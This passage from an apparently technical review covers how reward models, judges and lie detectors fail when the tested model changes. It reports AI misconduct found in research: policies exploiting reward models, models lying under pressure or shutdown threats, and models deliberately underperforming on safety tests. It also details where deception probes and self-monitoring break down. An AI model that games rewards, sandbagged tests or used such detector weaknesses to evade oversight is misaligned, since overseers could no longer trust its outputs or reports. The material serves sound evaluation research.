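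Similar curves appear in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Both studies used a model in place of human judges. Their curves therefore leave out any errors that model makes, and a policy trained on real human preferences could get worse sooner.

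### Fresh comparisons from the latest policy

If the trouble comes from answers that the comparisons don't cover, the natural remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta did this for its Llama 2-Chat models. Meta collected human preferences in batches, using answers from the latest version of the model, so that the reward model would be trained on the kind of answers the policy was now giving. Annotators also moved from fairly simple prompts to harder ones.

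Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of such a procedure, but didn't test the procedure itself. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score is higher by β × d × log k than with a single round. At the distance where the score from a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. The formula must also fail when the rounds become very short. Fresh comparisons don't reduce the loss from ordinary noise, which affects α.

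Collecting more comparisons from the old policy seems to help much less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the possible gain depends on both the number of comparisons, M, and the permitted KL divergence, K. In their simplified model, where answers' true rewards are independent and normally distributed, the gain grows roughly as

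√(min(log M, K))

When the number of comparisons, M, is small, log M is smaller than the KL divergence, and allowing more divergence adds no real improvement. Increasing M from 1,000 to a million doubles log M, so the developer can use twice the KL divergence, but the largest possible gain rises by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. So the evidence for slow growth is strong, but the exact form is less certain. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, rather than training a policy. They also left choosing new comparisons based on earlier results to future work, so the study doesn't show how much better fresh comparisons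 would be.

### How much the shift can magnify an error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound on the damage. A policy's measured performance can differ from its true performance because the test uses a limited number of prompts and answers, because the KL penalty is only an approximation, or because the reward model is wrong about the new policy's answers. For the reward model's part, they prove that

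average error on the new policy's answers ≤ C × √L

L is the reward model's average squared error on the distribution that supplied its training data. C measures how poorly that distribution covers the new policy. Each answer's importance weight is its new probability divided by its old one, and C is the square root of the average of the squared weights over the old distribution. C is 1 if nothing has changed, and it grows quickly if the new policy often gives answers that used to be rare.

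In the made-up example, √L is 0.014 and C is 4.0, so the bound is 0.057. The actual error is 0.039, over two thirds of the bound. If training had instead made an equally rare but correctly scored answer common, C would be the same but the average error would be zero. The bound covers the worst case, in which the policy moves toward the reward model's mistakes, and optimisation comes fairly close to it.

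Tang and colleagues also split C into a part for prompts and a part for answers. The split is useful because the two parts have different remedies. The developer needs comparisons on harder questions if users ask harder questions than the annotators did, or comparisons between the policy's current answers if the prompts are the same but the policy has changed.

The bound is more useful for this kind of diagnosis than for calculating a value. Finding L requires the true rewards, and C is enormous for long text because the importance weights vary widely. If the logarithms of the probability ratios are roughly normal, C is about exp(KL), which is 7 when the KL divergence is 2 nats and 22,000 when it is 10. Rewards in the theory run from 0 to 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative.

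### Three experiments from 2026

Three recent papers tracked reward models while the policy changed. The results are mixed.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports a discouraging result from creative writing. Judges that reason before answering did better on fixed data than judges that answer directly, but they often did worse in training. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the labels for all the judges. The fixed data consisted of pairs of stories by human writers. In training, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt and learned from the judge's choice, so the judge was always judging the current policy's text.

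According to the gold judge, policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak than those trained with reasoning judges in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of pairwise comparisons. The policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more between their peak and the end of training, 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges.

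A similar reversal occurred within a single judge's training. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold labels 79.2% of the time after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version was the better source of reward.

This looks like overoptimization, but the researchers say their data don't identify the mechanism. They trained the two kinds of judges with different methods, so the judges differed in more than reasoning. The gold judge also answered immediately, as the direct judges did, and may share some of their preferences. When a different model compared 80 pairs of the best stories, the policies trained with direct judges won 42, nearly a tie. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy that the gold judge rated highly had the same opening line. The paper is good evidence against choosing a judge only by its accuracy on human-written stories, but much weaker evidence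 that reasoning makes a judge worse for training a policy.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), by Agnihotri and Kapoor, reports a more encouraging result in mathematics. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a judge with about 26 billion parameters to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and gave that probability to the policy as its reward. They adjusted the judge's probabilities using 1,024 answers from four other models, then froze the judge. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 25,600 answers in each run of 100 training steps. A program checked every answer against the answer key, but the policy never received the results.

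The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers throughout the run. If the policy had been learning to exploit the judge, the reward would have risen above that share. Accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after training on the answer key and 72.8% after training on a random reward.

The judge's *calibration*, the match between its probabilities and the actual frequencies, also held up fairly well. The researchers grouped answers by the judge's probability, compared each group's average probability with the share of answers that were correct, and averaged the differences. The average difference was 0.074, against 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. So in this case, a check on other models' answers carried over to a new policy.

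The judge's calibration didn't carry over to harder problems. In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy usually failed. The judge's average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Its scores still separated correct from incorrect answers well, but its probabilities were too high. This appears to be mostly what Tang and colleagues call a prompt shift, because Agnihotri and Kapoor had adjusted the judge on problems of mixed difficulty.

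*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between ranking and calibration. A *critic* is a network that predicts, as a policy writes, whether the finished answer will be correct. Developers normally discard it after training. Li and colleagues instead froze one and used it as the only reward for a model with 4 billion parameters. The reward was 1 if the critic's length-adjusted score was above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

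In the healthy runs, the critic's ability to rank answers did not decline significantly over 310 steps, as measured by AUC (the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one). Over the same period, the best threshold moved between 0.33 and 0.64, while the threshold in use stayed at 0.52.

The fixed threshold made the policy look better than it was. At the start, the share of answers that earned a reward was at most 1 percentage point above the share that was correct. By step 300, the difference was 4.5 to 5.4 points. The true success rate on the training problems had risen by only 1 or 2 points, so most of the apparent improvement was false. On separate tests, the policy still averaged 41.1%, about the same as the 41.8% for a policy trained with correct labels.

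The stable AUC could also hide a decline in how well the critic ranks answers to the same problem. The test for drift used an AUC that pools answers to different problems, so a critic could score well by recognising which problems are easy. After reading only the first 256 tokens of each answer, this critic had a pooled AUC of 0.96 but was barely better than chance at ranking answers to the same problem. It ranked them much better after reading complete answers.

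It is also hard to predict which runs will be healthy. When Li and colleagues used the critic's score as the reward, with no adjustment or threshold, the policy exploited the critic's preference for short answers and cut the length of its answers by 73% within 100 steps. In a run with a partly adjusted score, the share of answers that the policy finished within the length limit fell from 36% to 2%, but the critic's AUC remained high, falling from 0.968 to 0.932.

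The two mathematics papers studied favourable cases. Every answer was either right or wrong, one judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, and the critic was trained on over 560,000 labelled answers by earlier versions of the same policy. Stories and most safety questions have no answer key. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that many reward models still generalise poorly when the subject, difficulty or format of the answers changes. None of the three experiments measured how often a policy did something harmful.

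### What to log during training

A developer can't tell from the reward alone whether training is going well, but a modest number of extra labels would help. The developer can collect labels on the current policy's outputs at regular intervals, using the same prompts each time so that changes in the results come from the policy.

**Accuracy on fresh pairs** shows whether the reward model still ranks the policy's answers correctly. Both answers in a pair should respond to the same prompt, so that recognising easy prompts doesn't raise the reward model's accuracy. With 400 pairs and an accuracy of about 80%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Accuracy can fall even if the reward model hasn't got worse, because two answers from a better policy may be closer in quality and harder to rank. If a second person labels some of the pairs and the two people also agree less often than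 before, harder pairs are a likely explanation.

**Calibration** can fail while the ranking holds, as it did for the critic and on the hard mathematics problems. To check an ordinary reward model's calibration, the developer can take the pairs in which it gives one answer a 90% chance of being preferred and see whether people prefer that answer about 90% of the time. Recalibration can take few labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor used 100 labelled answers to coding problems to reduce their judge's calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090. But recalibrating doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't help if the reward model scores a harmful answer above a refusal.

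**The gap to an independent label** is the average reward minus the average label on the same answers, with both on the same scale. A constant gap does little harm, but a growing one suggests the policy is exploiting the reward model. If the errors are about as large as in Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run, 400 labels are enough to measure the gap to within about 3 points, just precise enough to detect the growth Li and colleagues found.

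The labels used to test the reward model should come from a person, a program that checks answers, or a judge with different training data, because a judge that shares the reward model's mistakes won't reveal them. The developer should keep these labels out of training. If the developer uses some of them to choose the final version of the policy, it should set others aside to evaluate that version. Otherwise the chosen version will tend to look better than it is.

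Random samples of this size will usually miss rare harmful answers. Labelling the highest-reward answers is a better way to find the harmful ones that training is about to make common. In the made-up example, the ten highest-scoring of 25,600 answers from the early policy would include a harmful one 92% of the time, before any training. Real scores are more spread out, so the search would take more labels. These results can't be used to estimate a failure rate, so the developer should keep them separate from the random sample.

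## Judges and detectors checked on another model's text

Even when an evaluation uses fresh answers from the tested model, it relies on a judge whose error rates were usually measured on other models' text. When failures are rare, a small change in those error rates can affect the result more than the failures themselves do.

### When most of the flags are false

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. Together they determine how many answers it flags overall:

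measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 0.1% of the tested model's answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 0.5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 answers, the judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 500 of the 99,900 safe ones. The measured rate is 0.59%, almost six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flags are false.

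*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. It solves the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example this gives exactly 0.1%, because the error rates are correct. In practice the evaluator estimates them from a *calibration set* of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose that set came from an older model, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the new model's safe answers instead of 0.5%. The measured rate is then 1.09%, and the corrected rate is 0.66%, more than six times the true rate. If the judge instead wrongly flags only 0.3% of the new model's safe answers, the corrected rate is −0.12%, which an evaluator would probably report as zero. A change in sensitivity affects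 the corrected rate less. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 45%, the corrected rate would be about half the true one.

Even a calibration set from the model being evaluated has to be very large. Among 1,000 safe answers, the judge would wrongly flag about five, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.2% for the false-positive rate. Measuring that rate to within 0.05 percentage points, half the true failure rate, would take about 76,000 labels.

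Real judges can be much less accurate than the one in this example. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a panel of judges that misses 16.4% of hazardous responses to adversarial prompts and flags 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. At those rates, a model that never failed would have a measured failure rate of 38%, and one that failed 10% of the time would have a measured rate of 42%. The benchmark's documentation warns against treating its absolute rates as precise, and its grades compare each system with a fixed reference system. This comparison removes the effect of the judges' errors only to the extent that those errors are equally common on both systems' text.

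### The same judge on different models

How much two safety judges disagree can depend on which model wrote the responses. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of medical safety, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 3,534 responses. GPT-5.4-nano labelled 1,147 responses unsafe that Claude Sonnet 5 labelled safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. The judges' unsafe rates differed by 54 percentage points on Gemini 3.5 Flash's responses, but by less than 5 on Grok 4.3's. The disagreement alone doesn't show which judge was right, but no single adjustment could reconcile them on both models.

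*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with human labels. The researchers attacked four open models and kept responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. People labeled 6,642 of these responses and considered 78% harmless. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. For harmful requests in their plain form, HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's.

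The title's comparison to a coin flip applies only to responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful. That set contained few easy cases, such as plain refusals, so the same judges would do better on a random sample. The study also can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed, because people labelled only the flagged ones.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is an older comparison that covers more models but is harder to interpret. It tested moderation classifiers, which developers use to block harmful text, on responses from ten models. It reports F1, a score out of 100 that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. The classifier Llama Guard 3 scored 91.2 on responses from Starling and 60.0 on responses from Llama 2.

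Part of that gap may come from the mix of responses rather than the classifier, because F1 falls when harmful responses are rare, even if both error rates stay the same. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate has an F1 of 92 if half the responses are harmful and 63 if only 5% are. Most of the classifiers had their lowest score on Llama 2's responses, as would happen if Llama 2 gave fewer harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoids this problem by balancing its subset.

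Writing style can also change a judge's error rates. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in the style of a story. New human labels matched the original ones, so the rewriting had not changed which responses were harmful. But HarmBench's judge missed 36% of the harmful responses instead of 12%, and another judge, WildGuard, missed 12% instead of 2%. Llama Guard 3 caught slightly more harmful responses but flagged 18% of the safe ones instead of 12%. Rewriting the responses with bullet points made little difference. The figures are rough because only 50 of the responses were harmful, but the experiment isolates the effect of style, which developers often deliberately change through fine-tuning.

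Borrowed error rates can reverse a comparison between two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used biology questions with known answers, so the judges assessed correctness rather than harm. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed Gemma 3 12B as 11.5 points less accurate. The standard correction, with one set of error rates for both models, widened this false deficit to 21.8 points.

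The correction divides by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so it magnifies any mismatch when that difference is small. The difference for this judge was 0.53 on Qwen's answers and only 0.18 on Gemma 3's. A different correction used labels for each model's own answers. It put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8, so even labels from the right model don't fully correct the estimate when a judge is this poor.

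### Lie detectors trained on a model's own lies

If judges do worse on unfamiliar text, they could be trained on the tested model's own text. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project with Anthropic. Earlier lie detectors had failed on new kinds of lie, possibly because they had been trained on lies that the model under test hadn't told.

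A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. The researchers therefore asked each model a question neutrally, then asked it again under pressure, such as a role-play or a threat of shutdown. They treated a contradiction between the two answers as a candidate lie. They used 12 settings, including flattery of a mistaken user, deliberately bad chess moves and false explanations of how the model had reached an answer. This produced about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. GPT-5, which was given the facts, then reviewed the labels and changed about 25% of them.

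The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies, using half the types of lie for training and the other half for testing. They measured performance by *AUROC* (also called AUC), the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random truthful response, where guessing gives 0.5. On types of lie in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning.

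AUROC can make a detector look more useful than it is, because it doesn't depend on the evaluator's threshold for flagging. Suppose the scores of lies and truths follow two bell curves of equal width, and the evaluator accepts a 1% false-positive rate. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 then catches half the lies, while one with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.75 catches only 6% to 9%.

Training the detectors on the model's own lies was not enough to make them generalise. They seem to have learned what each setting looked like. Training on one kind of pretended inability helped them recognise deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play, and combining more types of lie in the training data didn't help with unseen types.

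The source of the text may still matter. The study varied the type of lie, and some of its labels may be wrong in ways that on-policy data can't fix. For example, a model playing a company spokesperson may have adopted different beliefs with the role, in which case contradicting its earlier answer isn't clearly a lie.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, instead varied the source of the text used to train their detector. The detector was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity rather than its words. They trained some probes on text written by people or leading commercial models, and others on text from the model being fine-tuned. At the highest sensitivity settings, a probe trained on text from other sources flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's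 truthful responses. With a 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on the model's own text had a low false-positive rate up to a sensitivity of 90%.

The type of training data mattered in this study too. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a probe trained on the same dataset as the test flagged 0.3% of honest Llama responses, while probes trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. For Qwen, training on a different dataset raised the rate from 1.9% to at least 43%. An evaluator who checked only sensitivity would have missed these increases in false positives.

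Yet off-policy training has sometimes worked very well. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on simple material, such as responses under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated chat responses, a probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this insufficient as a robust defence. At those rates, if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about 91% of the flags would be false.

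Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, applied the honest-or-deceptive recipe to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The training text was true and false facts, fed to the model as if it had written them. AUROC varied widely across ten sets of the model's own responses: it was 0.984 in a game where the model was told to lie, 0.518 for deliberate underperformance, and 0.374, worse than guessing, for one set of lies under pressure. Probes trained on part of each test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the model's internal activity contained a usable signal.

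Instructions aimed at a particular kind of deception raised the worst result from 0.374 to 0.697. The 0.697 is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test results to pick the best of many probes. They recommend separate probes for different kinds of deception. The two studies used different models and different tests, so we can't tell why the recipe worked so much better in one than in the other, and an evaluator with a new model can't assume the better result.

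### Judges that grade their own answers

Developers often use a model to judge its own answers or those of a closely related model. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer contained commas or whether code passed a test. Most judges were more likely to wrongly pass an answer that failed a coding test if they had written it themselves. GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to pass its own failed answers than those of unrelated models, although its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. It may simply have missed the same bugs when judging the code that it had missed when writing it.

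On the instruction-following criteria, the bias was statistically significant for only two judges. On a medical benchmark without an answer key, it shifted scores by up to 10 points, though Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than other models'. A majority vote among five judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Other researchers doubt that self-preference is so widespread. A judge that can't solve a question may vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this and finds that only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference in 37,448 comparisons exceeds the baseline. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

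The dispute is partly about why judges favor some answers, which matters less when estimating a failure rate. If a judge misses the tested model's harmful answers because it shares the model's blind spots, the estimate is too low whether or not the judge prefers its own style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of the bias.

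In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) checked their judges more thoroughly than most. Their child-safety benchmark uses a panel of three judges, in which Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for 70% of the combined score. The panel agreed with parents' labels about as well as parents agreed with one another. It also accepted a stock refusal 99.9% of the time, but that is the easiest safe answer to recognise. The human labels covered answers from five models, while the benchmark results cover seven, including Claude Opus 4.6 itself, so the judging of at least two models had no human check. A modest bias in the judges couldn't explain the range of failure rates, from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58% for GPT-5.4, but it could affect the order of models with similar scores.

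Self-preference can also depend on where the judge sees the answer. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied models that monitor their own actions. In a coding test, models separated working from faulty code almost perfectly when they saw it in a new conversation (AUROC 0.99). When they rated code they had just written in the same conversation, AUROC fell to 0.89–0.92, mainly because they overrated faulty code. The effect was much weaker for code from another model, even in the same position in the conversation. A test with fixed examples from elsewhere would have missed most of the problem.

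### Labelling flagged and unflagged answers

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of the tested model's own answers, including some that the judge didn't flag. The failure rate is then

flagged share × harmful share of flagged answers + unflagged share × harmful share of unflagged answers

People's labels supply both harmful shares, so the evaluator doesn't need error rates measured elsewhere. In the opening example, the judge flags about 590 of 100,000 answers. If people label all 590, they find 90 real failures, so the failure rate is at least 0.09%. The judge is useful even though 85% of its flags are false, because failures are about 150 times as common among flagged answers as among all answers.

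The ten failures that the judge missed are much harder to find, since they are among 99,410 unflagged answers. A random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none, and the evaluator could then conclude only that the overall failure rate was below about 0.39%. If a sample of 10,000 contained none, that bound would fall to about 0.12%. Sampling more of the answers that came close to being flagged can reduce the number of labels needed, as long as the evaluator records how often each kind of answer was sampled and weights the results to match.

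Checking only the answers a judge flags would be a mistake. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge for AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It flagged nothing in one batch, and no correction can recover a failure rate from zero flags.

When failures are more common, Fiedler recommends starting with the failure rate from human labels on a random sample of answers. That rate is then adjusted by a multiple of the difference between the judge's rate on all the answers and its rate on the labelled ones. If the judge is uninformative, the multiple is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

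Human labellers also make mistakes. In a repeat test for *CAREBench*, two parents gave the same label only 78% of the time. When failures are rare, even very careful labelling can produce more false alarms than real cases. In the example, a sample of 10,000 unflagged answers would contain about one real failure, and labellers who wrongly labelled one safe answer in 1,000 as harmful would add ten false ones. A second person should therefore check every answer that the first labels harmful, without knowing the judge's verdict.

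The evaluator has to repeat the check when the tested model changes, but labeling a few flagged answers can be informative. Suppose a new version raises the flagged share from 0.59% to 1.09%. If the model has become more harmful and the judge's error rates have not changed, about 27 of 50 randomly chosen flagged answers will be real failures. If the model is as safe as before and the judge is wrongly flagging more of its answers, about four will be.

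## Conversation histories and agent runs written by another model

Even with a reliable judge, an evaluation can mislead if the tested model would not have had the conversation that precedes the graded reply. In a long conversation, much of what a model reads before replying is its own earlier replies. If an evaluator takes those earlier replies from a reference model, the tested model writes only the graded reply and has no influence on the conversation before it.

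### Fixed and live conversations

The static dialogues that Li and colleagues describe fix the whole history, while in interactive ones a clarifying question from the tested model may bring out a fact that changes the rest of the conversation. Evaluators can also write the user's messages in advance but keep the tested model's own replies in the history. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) compares the three designs. Simulated users can adapt to the model, but they make mistakes that obscure its performance. Scripted user messages are written for one expected course of conversation, so they penalise a model that takes another. Alkhouli and colleagues chose fully fixed histories because these isolate each reply and allow a direct comparison with a known correct answer.

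### Two opposite errors

Suppose a user asks, over several messages, about taking more of a painkiller than the label allows. If the earlier replies asked about symptoms and suggested seeing a pharmacist, the tested model's next reply is harmful 1% of the time. If they gave doses without asking anything, the next reply is harmful 30% of the time. When the tested model writes all the replies itself, 10% of its conversations are of the careless kind. Its failure rate at this point is therefore

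0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

A test with careful borrowed histories gives 1%, about a quarter of the true rate, while a test with careless ones gives 30%, almost eight times the true rate. These errors can occur even though the tested model wrote every graded reply, and even if the judge made no mistakes. An evaluator can measure the 1% and the 30% with borrowed histories, but can only learn that 10% of the tested model's own histories are careless by letting it hold its own conversations.

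### How departures add up

The longer a conversation lasts, the more chances the tested model has to leave the reference model's path. Suppose it leaves with probability 2% at each turn and never returns. After ten turns, it has left the path in about 18% of conversations (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

| Turns | Conversations that have left the path | Average number of replies begun off the path |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.2 |
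| 10 | 18% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 33% | 3.4 |
| 40 | 55% | 12.3 |

Doubling the conversation length roughly quadruples the values in the last column, because there are twice as many replies and each is about twice as likely to follow a departure. The growth slows once most conversations include a departure. If every departure leads to a careless conversation like the one about painkillers, the tenth reply is harmful 5.8% of the time. A test on the reference model's careful histories would still find a harmful reply only 1% of the time.

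Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a general result of this kind for models trained on fixed conversation histories. They compare the trained policy π with a reference policy π′, such as the one that wrote the histories. J is a policy's expected total reward over a conversation of H turns:

|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ R × (H × ε₁ + (H − 1) × ε₂ + … + 1 × ε_H)

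R is the largest possible absolute reward at one turn. Each ε is twice the total variation distance between the two policies' reply distributions at that turn, averaged over the reference policy's histories. If ε is the same at every turn, the sum is ε × H(H + 1)/2, which grows with the square of the number of turns, H.

Earlier turns have larger weights because a different reply at the first turn can affect the reward at all H turns, while a different reply at the last turn affects only one. The user's responses can't increase the difference between the two sets of conversations, because the user follows the same rule in both.

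The theorem assumes that shared rule, a bounded reward at each turn, and the same mix of openings for both policies. The result is an upper limit, so a model that notices its mistakes and recovers will do better. If ε measures differences in exact wording, the limit is as useless as the total variation bound is on long text. A figure like 2% makes sense only if ε measures differences in the kind of reply, such as careful or careless, and the kind is all that affects what happens next.

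An evaluation on fixed histories is slightly less exposed than the theorem implies, because the tested model writes the graded reply. Accounting for this, the same argument gives an upper bound of 0.9 off-path replies on average over ten turns at 2% per turn. The exact figure in the example is 0.85, close to that bound.

The limit also depends on how the evaluator counts failures. It grows with the square of the number of turns when the evaluator counts every harmful reply in a conversation. If the evaluator records only whether a conversation contained any harmful reply, the same reasoning gives a limit that grows in proportion to the number of turns. Wang and colleagues' experiments don't test the rate of growth, because the reward depended only on the final result and they compared training methods rather than conversation lengths.

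The experiments do show that live conversations have a problem of their own. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on mathematics tutoring and document editing. In tutoring, it reached 85.0% accuracy after training on fixed histories and 89.3% after training with a simulated user. In editing, it scored 33.8 after training on fixed histories but 26.1 after training with a simulated user, below the 32.2 it scored before any of this training. A simulated user may accept a bad edit that a person would reject, and the paper proves that errors of this kind have the same quadratic limit. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the simulator, the scores rose to 91.5% in tutoring and 34.6 in editing. However, the simulator learned from conversations in which a larger model played the user, so the result doesn't show how well it would imitate real people.

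### What earlier replies change in ordinary tasks

Some of the most direct evidence on borrowed histories comes from studies of capability. None of the experiments in this part measures safety.

*CONFETTI* tests how well assistants call software functions, for example to book travel. It contains 109 conversations in which one annotator played both the user and the assistant. At each function call, the tested model receives the annotator's version of everything that came before, including the correct earlier calls when a task needs several in a row, so it never has to build on its own mistakes. Alkhouli and colleagues warn that supplying these calls may inflate scores in later turns, because they show the model what a correct call looks like and which calls depend on which.

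Llama 3.1 405B appeared to do better in longer conversations, and Alkhouli and colleagues suggest that this may be because another model wrote the earlier replies. But only 25 of the examples had more than ten user turns, and some other models did worse in long conversations. The researchers didn't rerun the conversations with each model's own replies, so the size of any inflation in the scores is unknown.

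*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) varied which model wrote the conversation history. Its benchmark places up to seven related exchanges before a final request, and GPT-4 wrote the replies in those exchanges. A judge then compares the tested model's final answer with GPT-4's answer to the same request without the history. In an alternative version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, wrote the earlier replies.

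The change shifted six models' win rates by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, some up and some down, but did not alter their ranking. On a second measure, which compares each model's answer with its own answer to the isolated request, the top two models swapped places. Graf and colleagues conclude that the quality of the earlier replies affects absolute scores but usually not rankings.

This is mildly reassuring for comparisons, but the conditions were favourable. All six models were versions of Olmo 3 7B, and every user message made sense without the earlier replies, which limited how much those replies could matter. Both histories also came from reference models, one stronger and one weaker, so the experiment doesn't show how the tested models would do after their own replies.

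Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, started from each model's own conversations instead. They gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, 627 tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving mathematics problems. Each model received the whole task at once in one condition and piece by piece from a simulated user in the other. Every model scored lower in the second condition, by 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1.

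To find out how much the models' own replies contributed, the researchers kept the user messages the same, replaced every earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041).

Shorter histories might be easier for a model to handle, so Li and colleagues also repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In the 264 conversations used for this check, the single word raised the score by 0.069 and the repeated word raised it by 0.068, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

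The average change was small because large changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149. Across the models, scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required function calls and fell by 0.133 on coding, where the earlier replies were apparently useful. Among 1,924 conversations marked simply right or wrong, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The success rate rose by less than 6 percentage points, but about a quarter of the outcomes changed.

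The researchers then edited one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 63.7% of them, at least one edit improved the result, although most edits made no difference. The improvement is partly due to how the conversations were selected, because a conversation already marked wrong can't get worse. The effects were also somewhat unstable. Of 60 edits chosen for large effects, 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

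Keeping the user's messages fixed isolates the influence of the assistant's replies but makes the replays artificial, because a real user who received only "Acknowledged" would probably have complained. The edited histories also contain no advice, so the effect sizes can't be applied to a history full of another model's answers.

### Histories that contain harmful behaviour

Some safety researchers deliberately use histories with harmful content to test whether a model will follow them. The result can depend on details that have little to do with that content.

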